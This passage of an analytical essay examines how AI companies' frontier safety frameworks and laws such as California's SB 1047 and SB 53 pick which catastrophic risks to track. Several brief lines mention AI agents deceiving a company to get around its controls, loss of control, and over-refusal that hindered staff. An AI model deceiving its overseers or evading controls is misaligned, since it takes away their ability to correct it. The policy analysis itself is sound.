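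Google accepts that manipulation may be slow and that society can respond, and treats both as reasons for moderate safeguards. OpenAI left manipulation off its main list of risks for similar reasons. Both companies use capability thresholds, so the if-then form of those thresholds can't explain why they treated manipulation differently.

OpenAI has since listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets capability tiers for those three risks but not for manipulation, for which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore still doesn't hold back a model for being too persuasive.

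### Measured persuasion and demonstrated harm

The evidence that AI can persuade people has become much stronger since OpenAI removed the persuasion category. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. AI was better at changing attitudes than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These canvassers had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

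The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. AI shifted them by about 12.8 points, which is 5.9 points more (95 percent interval 4.3 to 7.5). A further experiment compared how well AI and professional canvassers persuaded people to donate real money to charity. It is particularly useful because it measured what people did, not only what they said they believed.

These are large effects for text conversations, but the study didn't test whether anyone could use them to cause a disaster. A manipulator would first have to get people to talk to the AI. If a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to have one of these conversations, and the full 12.8-point shift lasted until election day, the average attitude across all voters would move by only about a quarter of a point. To move it by a whole point, the campaign would have to reach about 8 percent of voters. An opponent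 with a similar model could also cancel some of the effect.

A company whose chatbot already talks to much of the electorate would have little trouble finding an audience to manipulate. Google lists its manipulation threshold under misuse, and it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Those measures might stop a rogue employee, but they would do little about a decision by the company's leaders, and a company is poorly placed to write a threat model that covers that possibility.

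The experiments raise the estimate of q, the probability that models have the capability, but provide little evidence about s, the probability that the capability leads to a catastrophe. The results come close to meeting the part of Google's threshold about changing beliefs and behaviour, but not the part about severe harm. An evidence-first critic could reasonably say the same about a model that scores well on virology questions. If strong test results and an uncertain path to disaster are enough to put biological weapons on the list, OpenAI needs another reason to leave persuasion off it. The best reason is that a successful biological attack could kill far more people than a successful influence campaign.

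Persuasion also matters to some of the risks that remain on the lists. Meta includes writing personalised scam messages among the abilities that could enable a catastrophic cyberattack. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy covers attacks in which a model must deceive people to succeed. A model's persuasiveness could therefore help it cross a cyber threshold, even at a company with no threshold for persuasion.

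### What Cohere does instead

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, used almost the same words as the critics when it introduced its framework, writing that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments face today (Cohere, 2025). It considers risks that are "known, measured, or observable" and assesses them in the setting where a customer will use the model.

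Cohere's framework sorts risks into malicious use and harmful outputs from ordinary use. It then gives example ratings for the likelihood and severity of four harms. If a company uses a model to summarise job applications, Cohere rates both the likelihood and severity of discrimination as high. It rates insecure code as medium to high on both. It considers child abuse material and malware severe but unlikely, because businesses usually control how their employees use the company's software.

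Cohere's response is closer to ordinary product safety than to an if-then commitment. Cohere corrects unrepresentative training data, tests models in the languages its customers use, and lets customers choose how strictly a model restricts its answers. It also treats unnecessary refusals as a possible harm. For example, a model that refused to summarise non-English applications more often than English ones would be discriminating. No other framework in the table includes unnecessary refusals so clearly among the harms to prevent.

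Cohere's framework shows that a company can build a safety policy around documented harms, but doing so still requires judgements about risk. Cohere rates discrimination as likely partly because "there is a large body of research" on it. A large literature is good evidence that a problem exists, but it doesn't establish how often it occurs in Cohere's models. Researchers have also written a great deal about AI and biological weapons, which Cohere doesn't rate.

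Cohere's approach also suits its business better than it would suit OpenAI's. A bank that gives a model to its staff knows who they are and can discipline them, while a public chatbot has millions of users whom nobody has vetted. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. But when customers run a model on their own computers, Cohere can't see what they do with it and depends on them to monitor it. If Cohere's models became capable enough to plan a serious attack, the company might get no warning from the harms observed so far.

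The word "measured" does not exclude catastrophic risks, though. A trial showing that a model helped novices with laboratory work would be a measurement, and Cohere could add a threshold for weapons without abandoning its principle. It would then need to decide whether to run such trials before it had evidence of a problem.

### Starting from the outcome

Meta describes its method as "outcomes-led". It first names a catastrophe to prevent, then works out scenarios that could lead to it, the abilities an AI would need for each scenario, and tests for those abilities. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

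One outcome Meta tracks is a large drop in the cost or difficulty of a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, AI makes it much cheaper to break into an organisation with typical security, perhaps to demand a ransom. Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, it gets the lowest risk rating. If it does better, it moves on to harder tests. It can reach the "high" rating by taking over at least one realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms. This is harder than AISI's simulated attack, which had no penalty for setting off alarms.

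Meta's procedure still depends on a threat model, though it makes that threat model easier to see. Meta has to decide which outcomes count before it can ask whether an AI model would contribute to them, and one of its criteria is that an outcome be "catastrophic." It also says that the outcomes need not reflect what its models can currently do. Google starts from paths to severe harm too, so the two methods differ less than you'd expect from their names. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are speculative would object to the list of outcomes instead of the list of capabilities.

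Meta partly answers the objection by assessing how much a model contributes to a whole scenario. Its assessment may consider money, restricted materials and access to a laboratory, which are among the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor say a biological attacker would still face. A model that answered every question about a pathogen could get a low rating if other obstacles still made the attack impractical. This brings some of s into the assessment, whereas a test of knowledge measures only q. However, for security reasons, Meta doesn't publish the detailed steps of its scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether it has judged those obstacles correctly.

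The method works less well for loss of control, because Meta assumes there that a catastrophe would eventually follow.

### Harms that build up

Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate over many small incidents. A threshold is most useful when evidence of harm would come too late to act on. If a harm grows slowly, people can measure it and respond while it is still fairly small, and there may be no single level of AI capability at which it begins. OpenAI's fifth criterion and Meta's fourth turn this practical limit into a rule by excluding harms that are both gradual and possible to remedy.

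Critics infer that the frameworks leave out bias, job loss and concentrated power. This is mostly true of OpenAI's criteria, though the reasons differ for each risk.

Discrimination fails several criteria. Employers discriminated long before AI, and courts can compensate the victims. However, AI might make discrimination "net new" by spreading one biased judgement across thousands of employers.

Job loss could meet the severity standard. If AI cost a million workers $50,000 a year each for four years, they would lose $200 billion, although employers and customers might gain more than that. But the losses would build gradually, and governments could offset some of them with benefits or training, so job loss would probably fail the fifth criterion.

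Concentrated power is the hardest risk to dismiss. It might be impossible to reverse once a few companies or officials had enough power, which would satisfy the fifth criterion. But no test of a model could measure this risk well, because it depends on who owns the model and what everyone else has. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some safeguards would make it worse.

Meta's list shows that the limit isn't absolute. Its third cyber outcome is large losses from scams, including long-running ones in which a fraudster wins a victim's trust. Such losses build up over many incidents, and it is unclear how they satisfy Meta's criterion about sudden or irremediable harm. Meta deals with this by identifying what currently constrains scammers, such as the labour of running fake accounts, and testing whether a model removes that constraint. A company could use the same approach for some other gradual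 harms by setting a threshold on the constraint instead of on the total damage.

Supporters of thresholds, including the companies themselves, reply that other policies and laws cover what the frameworks leave out. Google says its wider responsibility practices address other risks, and OpenAI says its safety work covers many harms below its standard of severity. Meta calls gradual or partly remediable harms "serious" and assigns them to other safety processes. A short list also helps because a company that had to run a catastrophe-style review for every possible harm might do all the reviews badly.

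The reply is fairly convincing when applied to discrimination. Many countries ban discrimination in hiring, and Cohere reminds customers that they may have legal duties of their own. An applicant who is unfairly rejected can complain without knowing anything about the model's capabilities. Casado also prefers rules of this kind.

The reply is much weaker for job loss and concentrated power. No company can run an unemployment system, and a company has little reason to write a policy that limits its own market power. Governments would have to act. Catastrophe frameworks don't prevent them from doing so, but could distract officials who came to think the frameworks listed all of AI's dangers.

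Leaving a risk to another policy can also change how a company treats it. Risks that OpenAI tracks get tests before release, a review by the Safety Advisory Group, and a promise to withhold a model until safeguards are adequate. Persuasion lost those protections when OpenAI stopped tracking it. OpenAI can still ban a political campaign that breaks its rules, but only after detecting it.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

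The companies also choose how firmly to commit to their lists. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, the most demanding commitment a company could offer. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

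A reasonable argument for the change is that if a competitor is about to build a similar model, a pause by one company may prevent little harm and leave the least careful developer in the lead. But AI companies often have close competitors, so a pledge that applies only to a clear leader may rarely apply.

Other companies have also made their commitments more flexible. According to Fortune, OpenAI previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Its 2025 framework allows the release of models with High capabilities once they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that it isn't meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Google considers what other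 public models can already do when it assesses a release.

In its earlier framework, as quoted by METR, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. The current version allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta determines. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

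These changes weaken the charge of being too cautious, at least against the companies' own policies. The most drastic safeguard was a halt to development, and Anthropic has given itself a way to avoid one. The charge still applies to less drastic measures, such as the biological safeguards that companies adopted without proof and the refusals that hindered Hugging Face's staff. Companies seem more willing to accept precautions that inconvenience some of their users than precautions that would let a competitor get ahead.

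Promising to pause only with a significant lead weakens the neutrality argument more. Let g be the probability that a developer has such a lead when the dangerous capability appears. The condition multiplies both the expected burden of the pause and its expected benefit by g. If g is 20 percent, a doubter expects to bear a fifth of the burden, but a worried signatory gets only a fifth of the protection. Karnofsky's bargain offered the worried signatory protection in exchange for accepting continued development until the capability appeared, and a small g removes most of that protection.

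Companies can still show restraint without such a pledge. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public less than two months after the new policy took effect, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But case-by-case decisions give outsiders much less to rely on than a promise does. People who want a company to stop even when a competitor is close behind would need a rule that binds the competitor too.

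## How catastrophe thresholds entered the law

Only governments can bind every competitor to a rule, and Karnofsky expected them to do so eventually. In 2024, he sketched a path in which companies would first publish voluntary commitments for a year or two while they learned what worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Governments could then turn the proven commitments into regulation, perhaps within about two years. He thought developers should end up "regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves".

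California's legislature acted without waiting for the standards. It passed a bill about AI catastrophes two weeks before Karnofsky's paper appeared, and a weaker successor became law a year later. Such legislation is a good test of the charge that thresholds entrench the leading developers' view of risk, because a statute can impose a view of risk on everyone, whereas a company's own policy binds only that company.

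### SB 1047

An early version of Senate Bill 1047, by California State Senator Scott Wiener, used a capability threshold. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the threshold was whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to cause a catastrophe that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it. This is a test of marginal risk. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had such a capability or was close to having one. This version would have written something very like precautionary activation into law.

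The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped that trigger and used two other kinds of threshold. The first, based on compute and cost, limited the bill to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The second, based on risk, barred developers from releasing any of these models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

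The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

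It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model.

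One clause of the bill could have entrenched the leading developers' habits. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If those companies had all overlooked a danger, a developer that also overlooked it would look more reasonable. However, courts often judge care against common practice anyway, and the bill also required them to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated its own model's risks.

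### The objections and the veto

Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hurt academics, small companies and open models while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. She worried that developers would stop sharing models if they could be required to shut them down. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, which addresses that worry, at least formally. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

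Supporters replied that the bill would change little for most developers. Its campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, says that the vast majority of start-ups would have few or no new duties and that many leading developers already did similar tests. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* adds that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in common law, so nobody would have to prove a model safe. The point about existing tests supports both sides, because it suggests that the bill would have required little new work from the leading companies but would also have made their existing practice a legal duty for every developer it covered.

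In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the scholarly opposition to the bill to its "unstated premises". The bill did state its main premise, that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats by enabling weapons of mass destruction. But its findings gave no evidence of how likely this was and no reason to place the burden on AI developers rather than, for example, companies that sell laboratory materials. Ng objects largely to the lack of such a reason, and someone could accept that AI might help a terrorist and still think the bill regulated the wrong people.

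Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only large, expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also argued that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

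These reasons imply opposite changes to the bill. Covering small models would have extended it to many of the companies that Li wanted to protect, while a stricter demand for evidence would have narrowed it. Newsom rejected the bill's approach but accepted its premise that there was a problem to solve, which many opponents had disputed. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

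The veto message also counts against the claim that catastrophes crowd everyday harms out of politics. When Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophes, he mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

### From restriction to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics and policy leaders to lead the working group that wrote the 2025 California report. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

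| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
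| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, about five to eight companies currently fall under it.

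In Casper and colleagues' terms, SB 1047 contained substantive regulation, while SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor already support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so they could accept most of what SB 53 requires without sharing its premises.

Its definition of catastrophe is still narrow, covering only cases in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The definition excludes cyberattacks in which criminals closely direct the model, some of which SB 1047 covered, and any harm that builds up over many incidents, however large the total. Frontier safety frameworks and other laws address these harms.

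New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the proposed act also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, a narrower standard than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and set up an office to oversee them. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

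### How far the expert report explains the change

Legislators and supporters presented SB 53 as the product of the expert report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the law an attempt to codify the report's recommendations. The report accounts for much of what the law contains, including published safety information, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not for everything that legislators took out.

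*SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the report had highlighted independent evaluation, among other issues. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep assessments of their internal models out of public view. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

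Another change limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This can exclude incidents like the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if the AI agents involved had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. In the report, incident reporting was meant to build up evidence, and near misses are some of the best evidence available.

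The report doesn't fully explain the choice of risks either. It recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and the committee's analysis quotes this advice and continues, "To that end, this bill defines 'catastrophic risk'". But the advice applies to other harms too, as Kapoor and colleagues' finding about nonconsensual sexual images shows.

In the same analysis, the legislature's staff wrote that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs have already had real effects, but called widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of control "more speculative". SB 53 mostly covers the more speculative risks and leaves the others to other laws, so the charge that it addresses speculative risks doesn't depend on a critic's reading.

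The evidence for the choice was also uneven. For biological weapons, the analysis cites a classroom exercise in which chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour, but it does not compare this with what students could have found using a search engine. For chemical weapons, it cites researchers who altered a drug-discovery system so that it proposed 40,000 possible toxic agents in six hours. That was a specialised system of the kind Newsom worried about, and SB 53's compute threshold would almost certainly not cover it.

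The law applies a version of marginal risk in one place, by excluding information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a broad, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't defend its model by arguing that a rival's model already provides the same information. OpenAI's "net new" criterion similarly doesn't count other AI models as existing tools.

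### Who sets the thresholds now

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put capability thresholds back in the bill in July 2025, in response to the report. Under SB 53, large developers, rather than the state, set the thresholds. Each developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must then follow that framework, and it may not make false or misleading statements about whether it does.

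This is the clearest evidence for the charge of entrenchment. The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", and it based the law on them. A company can comply whether it sets its threshold high or low, and it can revise the threshold if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with full duties, so a company that cared only about money might find it cheap to violate the law.

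But the state's definition of catastrophe in SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the companies' definitions do. OpenAI's criteria require thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If lawmakers had merely copied the leading developers, they would probably have copied their numbers too. A company now has to explain how it deals with disasters that might fall below the threshold in its own policy. The state can't reject a bad explanation, but outsiders can read it.

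### What the companies asked Congress for

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal framework. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on California's and New York's laws and Illinois's SB 315, and stop states from regulating the same risks. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposed.

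| | Risks in the company's own policy | Risks in its federal proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, misalignment, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic (policy before 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research |

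The proposals mostly repeat the companies' own lists. OpenAI added nuclear and radiological weapons, which it doesn't track itself, and both companies added loss of control. Neither included manipulation, although OpenAI had listed it in its Frontier Governance Framework the month before. Anthropic counts automated research only where it could worsen one of the other three risks, so its threshold is less open-ended than OpenAI's.

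The companies disagree much more about enforcement. OpenAI wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but not to approve or block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Anthropic argues that there should ultimately be "a way to block or deter" dangerous releases and offers several options. In one, an agency could ban further releases if an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, the agency couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk and might have to go to court first.

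Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Its federal proposal would partly replace that promise with a rule for everyone, since the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike. The proposal is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company could make it either to slow competitors down or because it sincerely believed that pausing alone was useless.

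Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She calls the proposal's narrow definition of safety the "most consequential framing choice in the document". The definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which motivate most AI regulation and create recurring costs for a company that sells products. She considers the choice defensible, because catastrophes would do the worst harm, but also convenient for OpenAI.

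Khan's most important point for the entrenchment charge is that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed test for RSI or loss of control, and OpenAI suggests that CAISI develop one with the companies' help. A law could then look neutral and still take most of its content from tests that the companies shaped. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say.

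Khan also worries that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while building the tests and training the auditors would take years. If Congress acted on both at once, no working rules would be in place in the meantime. Because companies could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, the evaluations would also constrain them least when CAISI had the most work.

### The European list

The European Union arrived at a similar list through a different process. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". As the California report explains, regulators can also consider the number of users and other criteria, and a scientific panel can flag models below that threshold. The act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting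 after consulting companies, academics and civil society.

The Code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but have more discretion about which ones to pursue. An earlier draft made assessing many of these other risks optional, and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act protested that this weakened what they had agreed. The final text partly addressed their objection, but developers can still rule out discrimination as a systemic risk of their models more easily than they can rule out cyberattacks.

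The European list has already changed which risks OpenAI lists. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, the Code named manipulation three months later, and OpenAI listed it again in May 2026. So law can broaden a company's view of risk as well as entrench it. The change is modest, because OpenAI still wouldn't withhold a model for being too persuasive.

### Two charges of capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies steer the rules meant for them towards their own interests. AI companies face two quite different accusations of this.

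David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, made the free-market version of the objection in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In this version, a company that can afford to comply with regulation exaggerates the danger so that governments impose rules its competitors can't afford to follow.

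The AI Now Institute, a civil-society group that studies the power of technology companies, objects that stories about enormously powerful future AI distract from harms people already suffer and make the companies building it seem indispensable. Khan raises a related concern that OpenAI's focus on national security casts the leading companies as partners instead of "regulated parties".

Sacks's objection implies that catastrophe laws burden small companies heavily, while AI Now's implies that they demand little of large ones and don't address everyday harms. A law could conceivably have both faults, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

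### Three replies

Defenders of these laws point out that the cut-offs spare small firms. If complying with SB 53's full duties cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1 percent of revenue for any company that has those duties. Without the revenue cut-off, a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a large enough model would have to spend a quarter of that revenue on compliance. Legislators also raised the cut-off from $100 million to $500 million, which helped smaller rivals but not the leaders. This is strong evidence against Sacks's version for SB 53, but it is weaker for future laws, because Khan warns that audits and evaluations could still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up reaches the frontier.

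A second reply is that companies fought these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other industry groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists a large union and a state oversight body among the law's supporters. Companies don't usually fight rules designed to protect them, so their opposition counts against Sacks's version for the industry as a whole, though not for Anthropic.

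This does little to answer AI Now's version of the objection. Companies may fight a law in order to weaken it, and after the opposition to SB 53, legislators removed the audits and cut the penalties.

Defenders also say that academics and governments drew up similar lists independently. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and AI that evades human control. SB 53's definition is closer to that list than to any company's. But the first company frameworks appeared within weeks of the order, and the same specialists often advised both companies and governments. The lists probably influenced one another, so they aren't independent judgements.

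Academic lists also tend to be longer. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, as California's legislative analysis describes it, covered biological and cyber attacks as well as deepfakes, bias, job losses, privacy and market concentration. The report therefore supports including the risks that the laws cover, but it gives no reason for leaving out the others. AI Now mainly objects to those omissions.

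### What would show capture

Similar lists are poor evidence of capture because we would expect them with or without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that companies captured a law. They think the law would have a 90 percent chance of resembling the companies' lists if it was captured, and an 80 percent chance if everyone agreed about the dangers. Finding the resemblance should raise their estimate of capture only to about 33 percent. A company's support for a law is similarly weak evidence, since companies can support good laws.

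Comparing a law with the advice legislators received from outside the industry, and seeing who benefits from the differences, provides much stronger evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose legislators would drop a recommended safeguard at the companies' request with probability 0.6 if the process were captured and 0.2 otherwise. Seeing them do so should raise the same person's estimate of the probability of capture from 30 percent to about 56 percent.

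SB 53 provides some of this evidence. Most of the changes after the expert report made the law easier on developers, and according to the legislative analysis, legislators made them because of opposition. This shows that industry influenced how strict the law became. Such influence can also be an ordinary part of lawmaking, and smaller companies also gained from the higher revenue cut-off. There is much less evidence that industry chose which risks the law covers. Stronger evidence would be drafts or correspondence in which a company asked legislators to leave out a particular harm and they agreed without giving another reason.

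A law could also entrench the current list without regulatory capture. SB 1047 included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so it could have covered an unforeseen catastrophe. SB 53 has no such clause. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to review the definition of a catastrophe.
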